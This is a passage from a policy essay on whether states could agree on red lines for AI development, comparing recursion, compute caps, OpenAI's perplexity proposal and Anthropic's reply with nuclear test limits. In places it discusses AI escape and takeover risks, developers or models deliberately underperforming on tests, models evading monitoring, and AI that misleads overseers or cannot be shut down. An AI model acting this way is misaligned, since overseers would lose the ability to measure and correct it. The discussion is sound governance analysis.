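Hendrycks and Khoja answered their critics in September 2025. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead states to attack by mistake, but argue that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, with or without MAIM. If they are right, MAIM should be compared with a race in which governments are just as afraid and spy just as anxiously, but have never discussed what would provoke them. Even a rough shared idea of what is off limits would then be an improvement. This is probably their best argument, and MIRI's seven conditions don't address it.

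Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM has a usable line. They call an intelligence recursion "a specific activity worth deterring," and think that a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation by themselves would clearly justify disruption. MIRI had suggested that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time.

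In any case, they deny that deterrence needs precise lines. The law constrains people through vague words such as "reasonable," and they consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, particularly fragile. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't specified how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. Delaney similarly observes that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

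Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to sabotage a rival once it reaches "AGI," or artificial general intelligence, would be too vague to shape the rival's expectations. But they think states could begin with ambiguous lines and clarify them through ongoing talks. If talks fail, the rival would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

This also suggests an answer to the circularity MIRI describes. States can already learn something about rival projects through espionage and have some ability to disrupt them, so they can start with rough threats, use those to press for inspections, and set more precise limits once inspections exist. The threats may be worth making even if they can't stop a project. A rival that expects sabotage mainly in response to a recursion has a reason to choose less risky methods, and anything it spends on protecting its data centers can't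 go to research.

These examples of useful ambiguity may not fully apply to a capability threshold. A victim can see a blackout or an intruding jet, so the only vague part is how serious the act must be to bring a response, whereas a rise in AI capability may go unnoticed. The law can use a vague word like "reasonable" because a court will eventually rule on what it meant, but no court would do this for Washington and Beijing. Also, the power grid may have stayed on simply because no rival has yet wanted to take it down.

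The idea that sabotage sends a message is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim, elsewhere in the reply, that MAIM does not depend on attribution. They say the risk of sabotage deters a project whether or not the victim can identify the attacker, which may well be true. But a laboratory that blames its own software for a failed training run has received no message, and one that suspects sabotage by an unknown state can't tell whose threshold it crossed. Covert steps are the safest for the attacker, but they communicate much less than a missile strike would.

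### Having a capability and using it

Hendrycks and Khoja never claim that limits on activities are generally better than limits on capability levels. *Superintelligence Strategy* still lists expert-level virology among its critical capabilities, and they expect verification to support finer-grained restrictions eventually. But they defended an activity-based line against their critics and dismissed a capability threshold as vacuous. This concedes a good part of the argument for basing lines on activities when those lines have to work before inspections exist.

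An unsigned comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently from one of the paper's authors, calls recursion an "application" of AI and says a state should fear the gap between its rival's AI and its own, rather than the absolute ability of either. On this view, a fixed capability level would be the wrong trigger even if everyone could measure it perfectly, because a system that looks alarming when only one side has it may change little once both do. Recursion matters because it could turn a small gap into a large one.

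Drawing the line at recursion also separates having a capability from using it. A state could own AI systems able to do research alone and still keep people in charge of the research, much as it can keep warheads without launching them. However, a launch is visible from space, while a data center running a recursion may look much like one doing other work. And the rival could respond in kind only by starting its own recursion, which the line was meant to prevent.

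Delaney considers even this line "quite fuzzy and continuous." Barnett and Scher of MIRI treat the question of which activity could serve as a red line as open research. They stress that a state must detect a forbidden project before it can succeed. Once AI systems can automate research, such a project may succeed very quickly, even with limited computing power. Governments might then have to delete those systems, and it would be difficult to prove they had. If that is right, letting both sides keep the capability may not be safe.

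### What AI researchers think of the line

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether automated AI research had any red lines that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former researchers at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

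Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about whether red lines were a good way to deal with it. Even the supporters saw problems. A forecaster at a nonprofit said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. For example, a benchmark score is precise but may have little to do with an intelligence explosion. It is hard to measure "autonomous self-improvement", which describes the danger more directly.

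Some participants also thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance, and one researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare." Others said a red line set too early may forbid harmless progress and one set too late is useless. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy," which is close to Schelling's reason for liking crude rules.

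Almost everyone favored some form of transparency, such as mandatory reporting on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. But 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their best coding and research systems for internal use, where a rival would have the most trouble seeing them.

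The sample was small and not random, and a single author coded the themes, using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants' positions. The discussion was mostly about regulation, not threats between governments. But the objections about definition also apply to MAIM. A government planning sabotage would have to decide what counts as autonomous research, and it would know less than these researchers about what was happening inside the laboratory.

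### How much research AI does in late 2026

By January 2026, leading companies were using their own systems to speed up development, so that each generation of AI helped to build the next, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In June, Anthropic said that its Mythos model was edging closer to recursive self-improvement, and Chinese developers were trying to close the gap (Chow, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, 2026).

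*AI Just Reached A Tipping Point* (ProtectOurFreedom, 2026), a forum post summarizing a video, gives the most specific figures, though second-hand. It reports that Claude leads about 26 percent of Anthropic's model-development work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its codebase. It also reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that capability scores at Anthropic had been growing about 1.9 times as fast since October 2024 as before, and attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself.

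On these figures, Anthropic has not crossed the line that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, because people still lead most of the work. But the activity comes in degrees. Anthropic's index grades tasks by AI's role, from no involvement to leading the task to full automation. In China, 35 researchers have mapped out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026).

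The word "fully" in the definition of recursion picks out a natural endpoint. Having no people in the process differs in kind from having a few, just as no gas differs from some gas. But a project can gain a lot of speed before it reaches that endpoint. Suppose AI does a share f of the research n times as fast as people would, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research as a whole then goes 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as it would without AI. If n is 100, the results are as follows.

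| Share of research that AI does | Speed compared with research by people alone |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

A laboratory whose staff still did 1 percent of the work would move fifty times as fast as one without AI, but it would not be running a recursion in the strict sense. Real gains would be smaller, because experiments also need chips and time. An outside rival would probably be unable to tell whether AI was doing 99 percent of the work or all of it. Automating the last 1 percent would also double the laboratory's speed, so it would be strongly tempted to do so. One professor told Field and colleagues that people would become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them by all means.

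A rule could instead require human approval whenever an AI system improves itself. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed this in Beijing. The requirement is a yes-or-no condition, and in that respect it is a better line than any percentage. But a laboratory could satisfy it by having one employee approve every change the system generates.

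Companies in both countries speak openly about approaching the line. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic warning about self-improving AI while working to build it. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea." Companies would hardly advertise such plans if they expected a foreign state to respond with sabotage, so it seems unlikely that they recognize recursive self-improvement as a line yet, though their governments may.

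## Can a number turn AI capability into a workable limit?

The obvious number is the model's size, measured by how much calculation it took to train. Someone with no technical training can ask how big a model is, and an honest answer gives some idea of how dangerous it could be. The models behind the recent advances all took an enormous amount of calculation, which requires thousands of expensive chips that few companies or states can afford. A minister who can't follow an argument about benchmarks can still understand "nothing bigger than this," just as a minister in the 1950s could ask whether a weapon was nuclear without knowing how it worked.

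People can converge on a point along a smooth scale, such as size, if some numbers stand out. In one of Schelling's puzzles, players had to name a sum of money, which they would receive only if they all named the same one. Nearly all of them named a power of ten, most often a million dollars. Schelling also thought that bargainers are drawn to round figures, so that a car salesman who calculates his rock-bottom price as $2,507.63 is practically inviting the buyer to bargain him down to $2,500.

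### Counting operations

The usual measure of size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate for language models is six times the number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations. Ten times as many would take 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips a little over three months, running at 40 percent of their top speed. A rival can't see the operations, but it has some chance of noticing the chips and the power supply.

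Two laws already set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later rounds of training. Neither law stops anyone from training a larger model, but some treaty proposals would. A draft treaty MIRI published in 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has proposed a cap of 10²⁷.

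All four numbers are powers of ten, as we would expect from Schelling's puzzle. But they are equally round, so roundness can't single one out, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest. Like the roads on the commanders' map, any of them would have worked if it had been the only one. Precedent might eventually favor one. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance around the world. If other governments copied California's threshold, 10²⁶ could become the number everyone thinks of first.

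The wide gaps between powers of ten make some measurement error tolerable. Suppose a rival estimates the size of a training run from the chips and electricity it can observe, and is typically wrong by a factor of three. A run of 10²⁷ operations would be about two typical errors above a limit of 10²⁶, and the rival would recognize the breach 98 percent of the time. It could be confident about a tenfold violation but not a twofold one. That is probably good enough for a law that mostly requires paperwork, but less so for a government deciding whether its rival has broken an agreement.

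A bigger problem is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed falls to a third each year. A capability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁶ next year and 10²⁵ about two years after that. To keep covering it, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵ and then to 1.1 × 10²⁵. These aren't round numbers, and the rivals would have to agree on each new one. MIRI's draft treaty deals with this by also restricting research into better algorithms, but inspectors would have a much harder time detecting that research than a warehouse full of chips.

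A disclosure by Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish on December 4, 2026 is evidence of this erosion. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outsiders had guessed far more. Models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations would fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, though Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above that threshold.

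In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored computing clusters might already be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. He gave the example of a leading Anthropic model that had needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and estimated that methods from 2026 would reduce this to about 10²⁶. Even in this more reassuring case, a developer could now build one of the year's strongest models while barely reaching California's threshold.

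### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI has suggested measuring what training achieves instead of how much computation it uses. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If there are N tokens and the model gave the i-th one probability pᵢ, then

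perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative natural logs are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average is 1.04. The perplexity is e to the power 1.04, or about 2.83, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would score 1. Researchers often report the average without the exponential and call it log-perplexity or loss.

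Pachocki argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, also avoids a common problem with benchmarks: they stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum. Understanding AI traces this in MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, no model can score much above 93 percent by answering correctly. A limit set in MMLU scores in 2020 would have been useless within five years.

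OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. Pachocki says transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge below 0.8. If the figures are natural logs, the perplexities are about 2.69, 2.48 and less than 2.23.

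This is probably the best candidate so far for a focal point on a scale of capability. The number 0.8 is round, and something important seems to have changed near it. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organization METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around."

But it is 0.8 only on OpenAI's scale. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. Other developers can't run the test without that data, and if they had it, they could train on it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, adds that scores also depend on the training data and on how each model divides text into tokens. In the example above, a model that predicted the text equally well but treated each pair of tokens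 as one would give each of the two longer tokens a probability of 1/8, so its perplexity would be 8 instead of 2.83. Developers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would all have to agree to do it.

It is also unclear what the next number should be. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale, so 0.8 looks significant only in hindsight. There may be little time to choose. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.80 to 0.76 would take nearly two years at the old rate but takes about three months at the new one. But the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test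 data is limited.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman made a broader proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

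Perplexity is an odd measure for a limit relative to people. People are worse than even small language models at guessing the next token, so no score marks the point where AI overtakes them. Loosening the limit is also a problem, at least for rivals who aren't talking. A developer is supposed to show that it can monitor its systems well enough before it moves to the next limit, and there is no agreed scale for that either. A rival could not tell from outside whether a step was authorized or a breach. Schelling's negotiator who retreats to 49 percent similarly struggles to persuade anyone that he will stop there.

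### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve. Each company measures loss differently, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but a poor basis for a limit on its own. It measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It misses what the model learns next, in reinforcement learning, when it practices tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well. To show how much this matters, he compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures.

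| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan thinks a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. Since a limit is supposed to restrict the most a model can do, this is a serious defect.

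His next objection is that developers could cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could, with almost no effort, adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A cap would give developers a reason to make their models look weak, whereas the usual worry is that they inflate their scores. It is also much easier for a model to fail a test on purpose than to pass one it can't do.

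Kaplan also expects a cap on pretraining to push developers toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has some evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights a related point from the reply, that laboratories held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

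Kaplan calls his evidence preliminary, and his examples may make loss look like a worse measure of capability than it is, because they all come from roughly 2024 and 2025, when loss was unusually uninformative. Mowshowitz observes that, apart from GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, and that pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3. Even so, a cap on loss that missed most of the progress for nearly three years would have been a weak limit.

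Kaplan wants to track three things rather than a single number: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would place outside auditors in the laboratories to check these measurements. He links this to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

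The capability index accounts for reinforcement learning, but isn't very precise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the limit were 155, two careful governments could disagree about whether that model had crossed it. Equal increases in score also needn't mean equal increases in danger. If a model's success rate at attacking a power grid rises from 0 to 5 percent, that is a far bigger change than a rise from 80 to 85 percent.

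The two companies are closer than some headlines suggest. By Kaplan's account, Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements," not on loss alone. OpenAI's closest thing to a reply came in an MIT Technology Review interview, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes. Pachocki again preferred perplexity to ordinary benchmarks, which he said are open to interpretation and easy to game. That is a reasonable objection to Kaplan's index, but it doesn't address the table above. Anthropic says it has discussed the pace of development with OpenAI (财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026)).

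Pachocki's essay is somewhat like the parachutist's remark about the hill, but developers heard a competing suggestion within two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic can settle this by talking, and may well do so. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to match their restraint without talking would have to guess both the measure and the number.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Several AI companies already limit themselves by capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers publish safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this, a developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some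 without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

These thresholds describe the danger much more directly than perplexity, and a company can adopt them without anyone else's cooperation. But each company writes its own threshold, runs its own tests and decides what the results mean. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by citing upper bounds on its risk. A company can do this while its model fails a test that a dangerous model would have to pass, but it has no upper bound to cite once the model passes every available test.

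A company can prove to a rival that its model can do something with a demonstration, but proving that the model can't do something is much harder. A skeptical rival can always suspect that the company chose a test that would miss the ability or told the model to hold back.

### Lists of red lines

Some scientists and campaigners have tried to draw lines without numbers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety issued a list of five such lines in Beijing in March 2024. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on lines by the end of 2026. It suggested examples but left the choice to governments. The table sorts the items from both lists.

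| What the list would rule out | List | Closest kind of limit | Would a rival see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI copying or improving itself without human approval | Both | Development activity | Rarely |
| AI substantially helping people to make weapons of mass destruction | Both | Capability level | Only by testing the model |
| AI able to carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself | Beijing | Capability level | Not until someone uses it |
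| AI able to mislead its designers or regulators about these dangers | Beijing | Capability level | No |
| AI taking actions to gain undue power | Beijing | Act, but by the AI system | Sometimes |
| Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt infrastructure | Global Call | Act | Probably |
| Giving AI authority over nuclear launches | Global Call | Act | Probably not |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Global Call | Act | Only sometimes, even in battle |
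| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Global Call | Act against a state's own people | Partly |
| AI posing as a human being | Global Call | Act | Sometimes |
| AI that nobody can shut down | Global Call | Capability level | No |

Much of the difference between the lists comes from wording. The Beijing statement words three of its five items as things no AI system should "be able to" do, which makes them limits on capability. The Global Call mostly concerns the acts of using, deploying or releasing a system. The Beijing statement's item on cyberattacks would become a limit on acts if it instead barred states from letting an AI system attack another state's infrastructure. The victim would notice a breach but might not know whom to blame. The drawback is that both sides could then build such systems and keep them ready.

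Several of the acts in the table are nearly as hard to detect as the capabilities, so rewording a limit often isn't enough. Neither list mentions bombing a data center or stealing model weights. Both are mainly about what AI systems should be or do, and only incidentally about what rivals may do to each other.

### Which limits would need inspectors

A limit on perplexity or on a capability index would need explicit agreement. The parties would have to use the same units and the same test, keep the test data secret from every developer, and let someone examine models that companies use only internally. Governments have negotiated numerical limits before, such as those on the size of nuclear tests, but they had to write the number down and agree on how to measure it. OpenAI seems to accept that its limits would need the backing of an institution. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating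 everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

Caps on training compute also need inspection, though perhaps less of it. A California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026 would cap the compute that developers use to build more capable systems. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would have to publish monthly, independently verified reports of how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Satellites can't provide that breakdown, because the same chips can train a new model one week and serve customers the next.

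The total size of a country's data centers probably has the best chance of holding as a tacit limit, because it is hard to hide from a rival. Two governments could conceivably each stop at some round number of gigawatts because the other had. But this limit would restrict ordinary commercial services along with dangerous research, and if a frontier model needs less than 10²⁶ operations, each side could still train one while staying well below any ceiling its industry would tolerate.

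Amodei's waiting period and the Beijing rule on self-improvement don't require a capability scale. To check the waiting period, for example, a rival would only have to find out whether a developer used the new model for research before the period ended. But the evidence would be inside the company, so the rival would need inspectors or very good spies to get it. Rivals who had neither could not sustain such a rule between themselves.

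Releasing a model is different because everyone sees it happen. Rivals can download an open model or buy access to a commercial one, and run their own tests. Even without a treaty, two governments might therefore come to expect each other not to publish the weights of systems that are good at attacking infrastructure. They would still have to judge how much of that ability is too much, but both could test the same model.

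## What do earlier arms rivalries show about limiting acts and limiting levels?

Nuclear testing is the closest historical comparison, because the same governments tried both kinds of limit on it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap the size of their underground tests. In 1996 a much larger group of countries agreed to ban nuclear explosions altogether. Both limits came from negotiations, so they are weak evidence about how a tacit limit forms. But they are better evidence about how a limit lasts, because the rivals kept to each of them for years without a treaty in force.

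### A ceiling of 150 kilotons

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1974. It prohibits underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the delegations drafted the text with a blank for the figure and left the two leaders to agree on it at the summit. The figure of 150 kilotons did not stand out from 100 or 200, so the two sides would probably not have arrived at it without talking.

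After agreeing on a numerical limit, the two governments each announced separately in 1976 that they would observe it without waiting for ratification, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990. The delay held up an exchange of geological data and the yields of some past tests, which the two sides would have used to calibrate their instruments but had promised to share only after ratification.

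Without that exchange, American analysts had to judge Soviet tests from a distance. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1976), a fact sheet from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, says that both countries could use their own equipment to tell an explosion of this size from an earthquake. Working out the exact size was harder. Analysts estimated the yield from the magnitude of the seismic waves, using a formula based on American tests in Nevada. But the rock under Nevada weakens the waves more than the rock under the main Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blame this difference for overestimates of Soviet yields and for false accusations of cheating.

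A small difference in magnitude makes a large difference in yield. Suppose that

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

where a depends on the rock, and that a is 0.35 higher in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. An analyst who uses the Nevada value will overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A lawful test of 100 kilotons would look like one of 290.

In 1977, the Carter administration began correcting its yield estimates for the rock. The correction was sound. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* estimated the larger Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 using a different type of wave, and confirmed a large bias between the two regions. In *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Heritage Foundation complained that tests that had looked like 300 kilotons suddenly complied with the treaty. It treated the correction as a way to avoid confronting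 Moscow, which was an understandable suspicion. Even after the correction, the Reagan administration found that several Soviet tests had probably broken the limit.

Even without the bias, the estimates were rough. Analysts commonly assumed a factor-of-two uncertainty, so a measured yield of 150 kilotons meant a 95 percent chance that the true yield was between 75 and 300 kilotons. On that assumption, a 210-kiloton test had about a one in six chance of appearing legal. More measurements would reduce this random error but not the bias, so two governments using different values of a would have kept disagreeing as long as the tests continued.

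The United States and the Soviet Union settled the matter in 1988, when each measured an explosion at the other's test site. In June 1990 they agreed on new verification protocols. Van der Vink and Paine, who studied the negotiations, argue that opponents of a test ban had misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw.

The 150-kiloton ceiling counts against the argument that limits need to differ in kind. It was an arbitrary number on a continuous scale, yet both sides kept observing it even though one accused the other of exceeding it. They did so partly because it didn't restrict their weapons development much. A 150-kiloton test is large enough to develop most warheads, and designers could test the essential parts of a bigger one at reduced yield.

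### Why negotiators settled on zero

Serious talks on a complete ban began in Geneva in 1994. According to Arnett, all the participants wanted a ban on nuclear tests with no threshold, but they disagreed about hydronuclear experiments, which release only a small amount of nuclear energy. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat notes that nobody had defined "nuclear explosion." Some governments took "small" to mean the equivalent of a few kilograms of high explosive, while others took it to mean several hundred tons, which is more than the yield of some battlefield nuclear weapons.

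The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, recorded what the nuclear powers wanted to allow.

| Country | Largest test it wanted to permit |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms |
| United Kingdom | 40 to 50 kilograms |
| Russia | Up to 10 tons |
| France | 100 to 300 tons (reportedly) |
| China | None |

The top of the French range is more than 160,000 times the American figure. Each number suited the country proposing it. Other negotiators disliked the American figure because they thought skilled American scientists could learn a good deal about weapon design from 1.8 kilograms. China, which wanted to ban any release of nuclear energy in a weapons test, may have feared that it lacked the technology for very small tests. It also kept conducting large tests during the talks.

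France resumed nuclear testing in the Pacific in 1995, causing international outrage, and announced in August that it would accept a test ban without exceptions. Bill Clinton then chose a "true zero" ban for the United States, which would prohibit nuclear test explosions of any size. According to the Acronym Institute, France confirmed the same position on August 16 and the United Kingdom followed on September 14. Russia took longer to commit. A panel of scientists advising the US government had found that tests with explosive yields of a few pounds were of little use in maintaining existing weapons, which made such tests easier to give up.

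This is probably the best historical support for Schelling's remark about gas. Five governments in direct contact agreed to ban all testing after failing to agree on how much to permit. Public anger also played a part, because it made any exception look like a loophole. If France had resumed testing quietly, the negotiators might have agreed on a small allowance.

A zero-yield limit on nuclear tests was easier to agree on than to verify. An explosion inside a steel vessel with a yield equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT is almost impossible to detect from abroad, while seismometers all over the world can detect one of 150 kilotons. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield limit, and Russia denied it. A higher limit, of perhaps a kiloton, would have been easier to verify but much harder to defend as the right place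 to stop.

The treaty has never entered into force because some of the countries that must ratify it have not done so. Even so, the older nuclear powers have shown considerable restraint. The five of them had conducted 2,045 tests, by the counts in the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, but none is known to have conducted another full-scale test for well over two decades after 1996. India, Pakistan and North Korea did conduct tests during that period.

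### An explosion before 1967

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had to separate countries that could keep nuclear weapons from countries that had to renounce them. It used an act as the test, though it could have used a level, such as the amount of plutonium a country owned. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five countries qualified, and because each had tested openly, there was no dispute about which countries they were.

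The definition has kept the group closed, but it doesn't measure danger well. India exploded a device in 1974 and is not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. South Africa built six bombs without exploding any, then dismantled them. Israel almost certainly has nuclear weapons but has never acknowledged a test. A country with the materials and skills to build a bomb in a few months counts as non-nuclear, just like one with no reactor.

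The treaty also forbids other members to "manufacture" nuclear weapons, without defining where manufacture starts. So exploding a device was a good test for sorting countries in 1968, but governments that wanted to stop a new program long before any explosion had to find an earlier step to limit, which led them to enrichment.

### Iran's enrichment levels

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can measure the percentage in a sample precisely, so Iran's nuclear program is a good test of how a limit on capability fares when measurement isn't the problem.

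In September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line near the top, at a mark labeled 90 percent. He meant 90 percent of the way to having enough material for a bomb, though many people thought he meant uranium enriched to 90 percent. Analysts took the line to be about 240 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent. Iran then stayed below this amount by converting some of its gas into reactor fuel material, so Netanyahu could say that it had respected his line. But his critics could say that Iran had gone around the line, because it also installed more centrifuges, including faster ones, which shortened the time it would need to make a bomb.

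The 2015 nuclear agreement replaced this line with a negotiated one. Iran could enrich uranium to at most 3.67 percent and stockpile at most 300 kilograms of it. It accepted these limits and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits about a year later.

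The levels it then passed were less evenly spaced than the percentages suggest. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work, using the value function V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the share of uranium-235. Making P kilograms of product from F kilograms of feed, with T kilograms of waste, takes

P·V(product) + T·V(waste) − F·V(feed)

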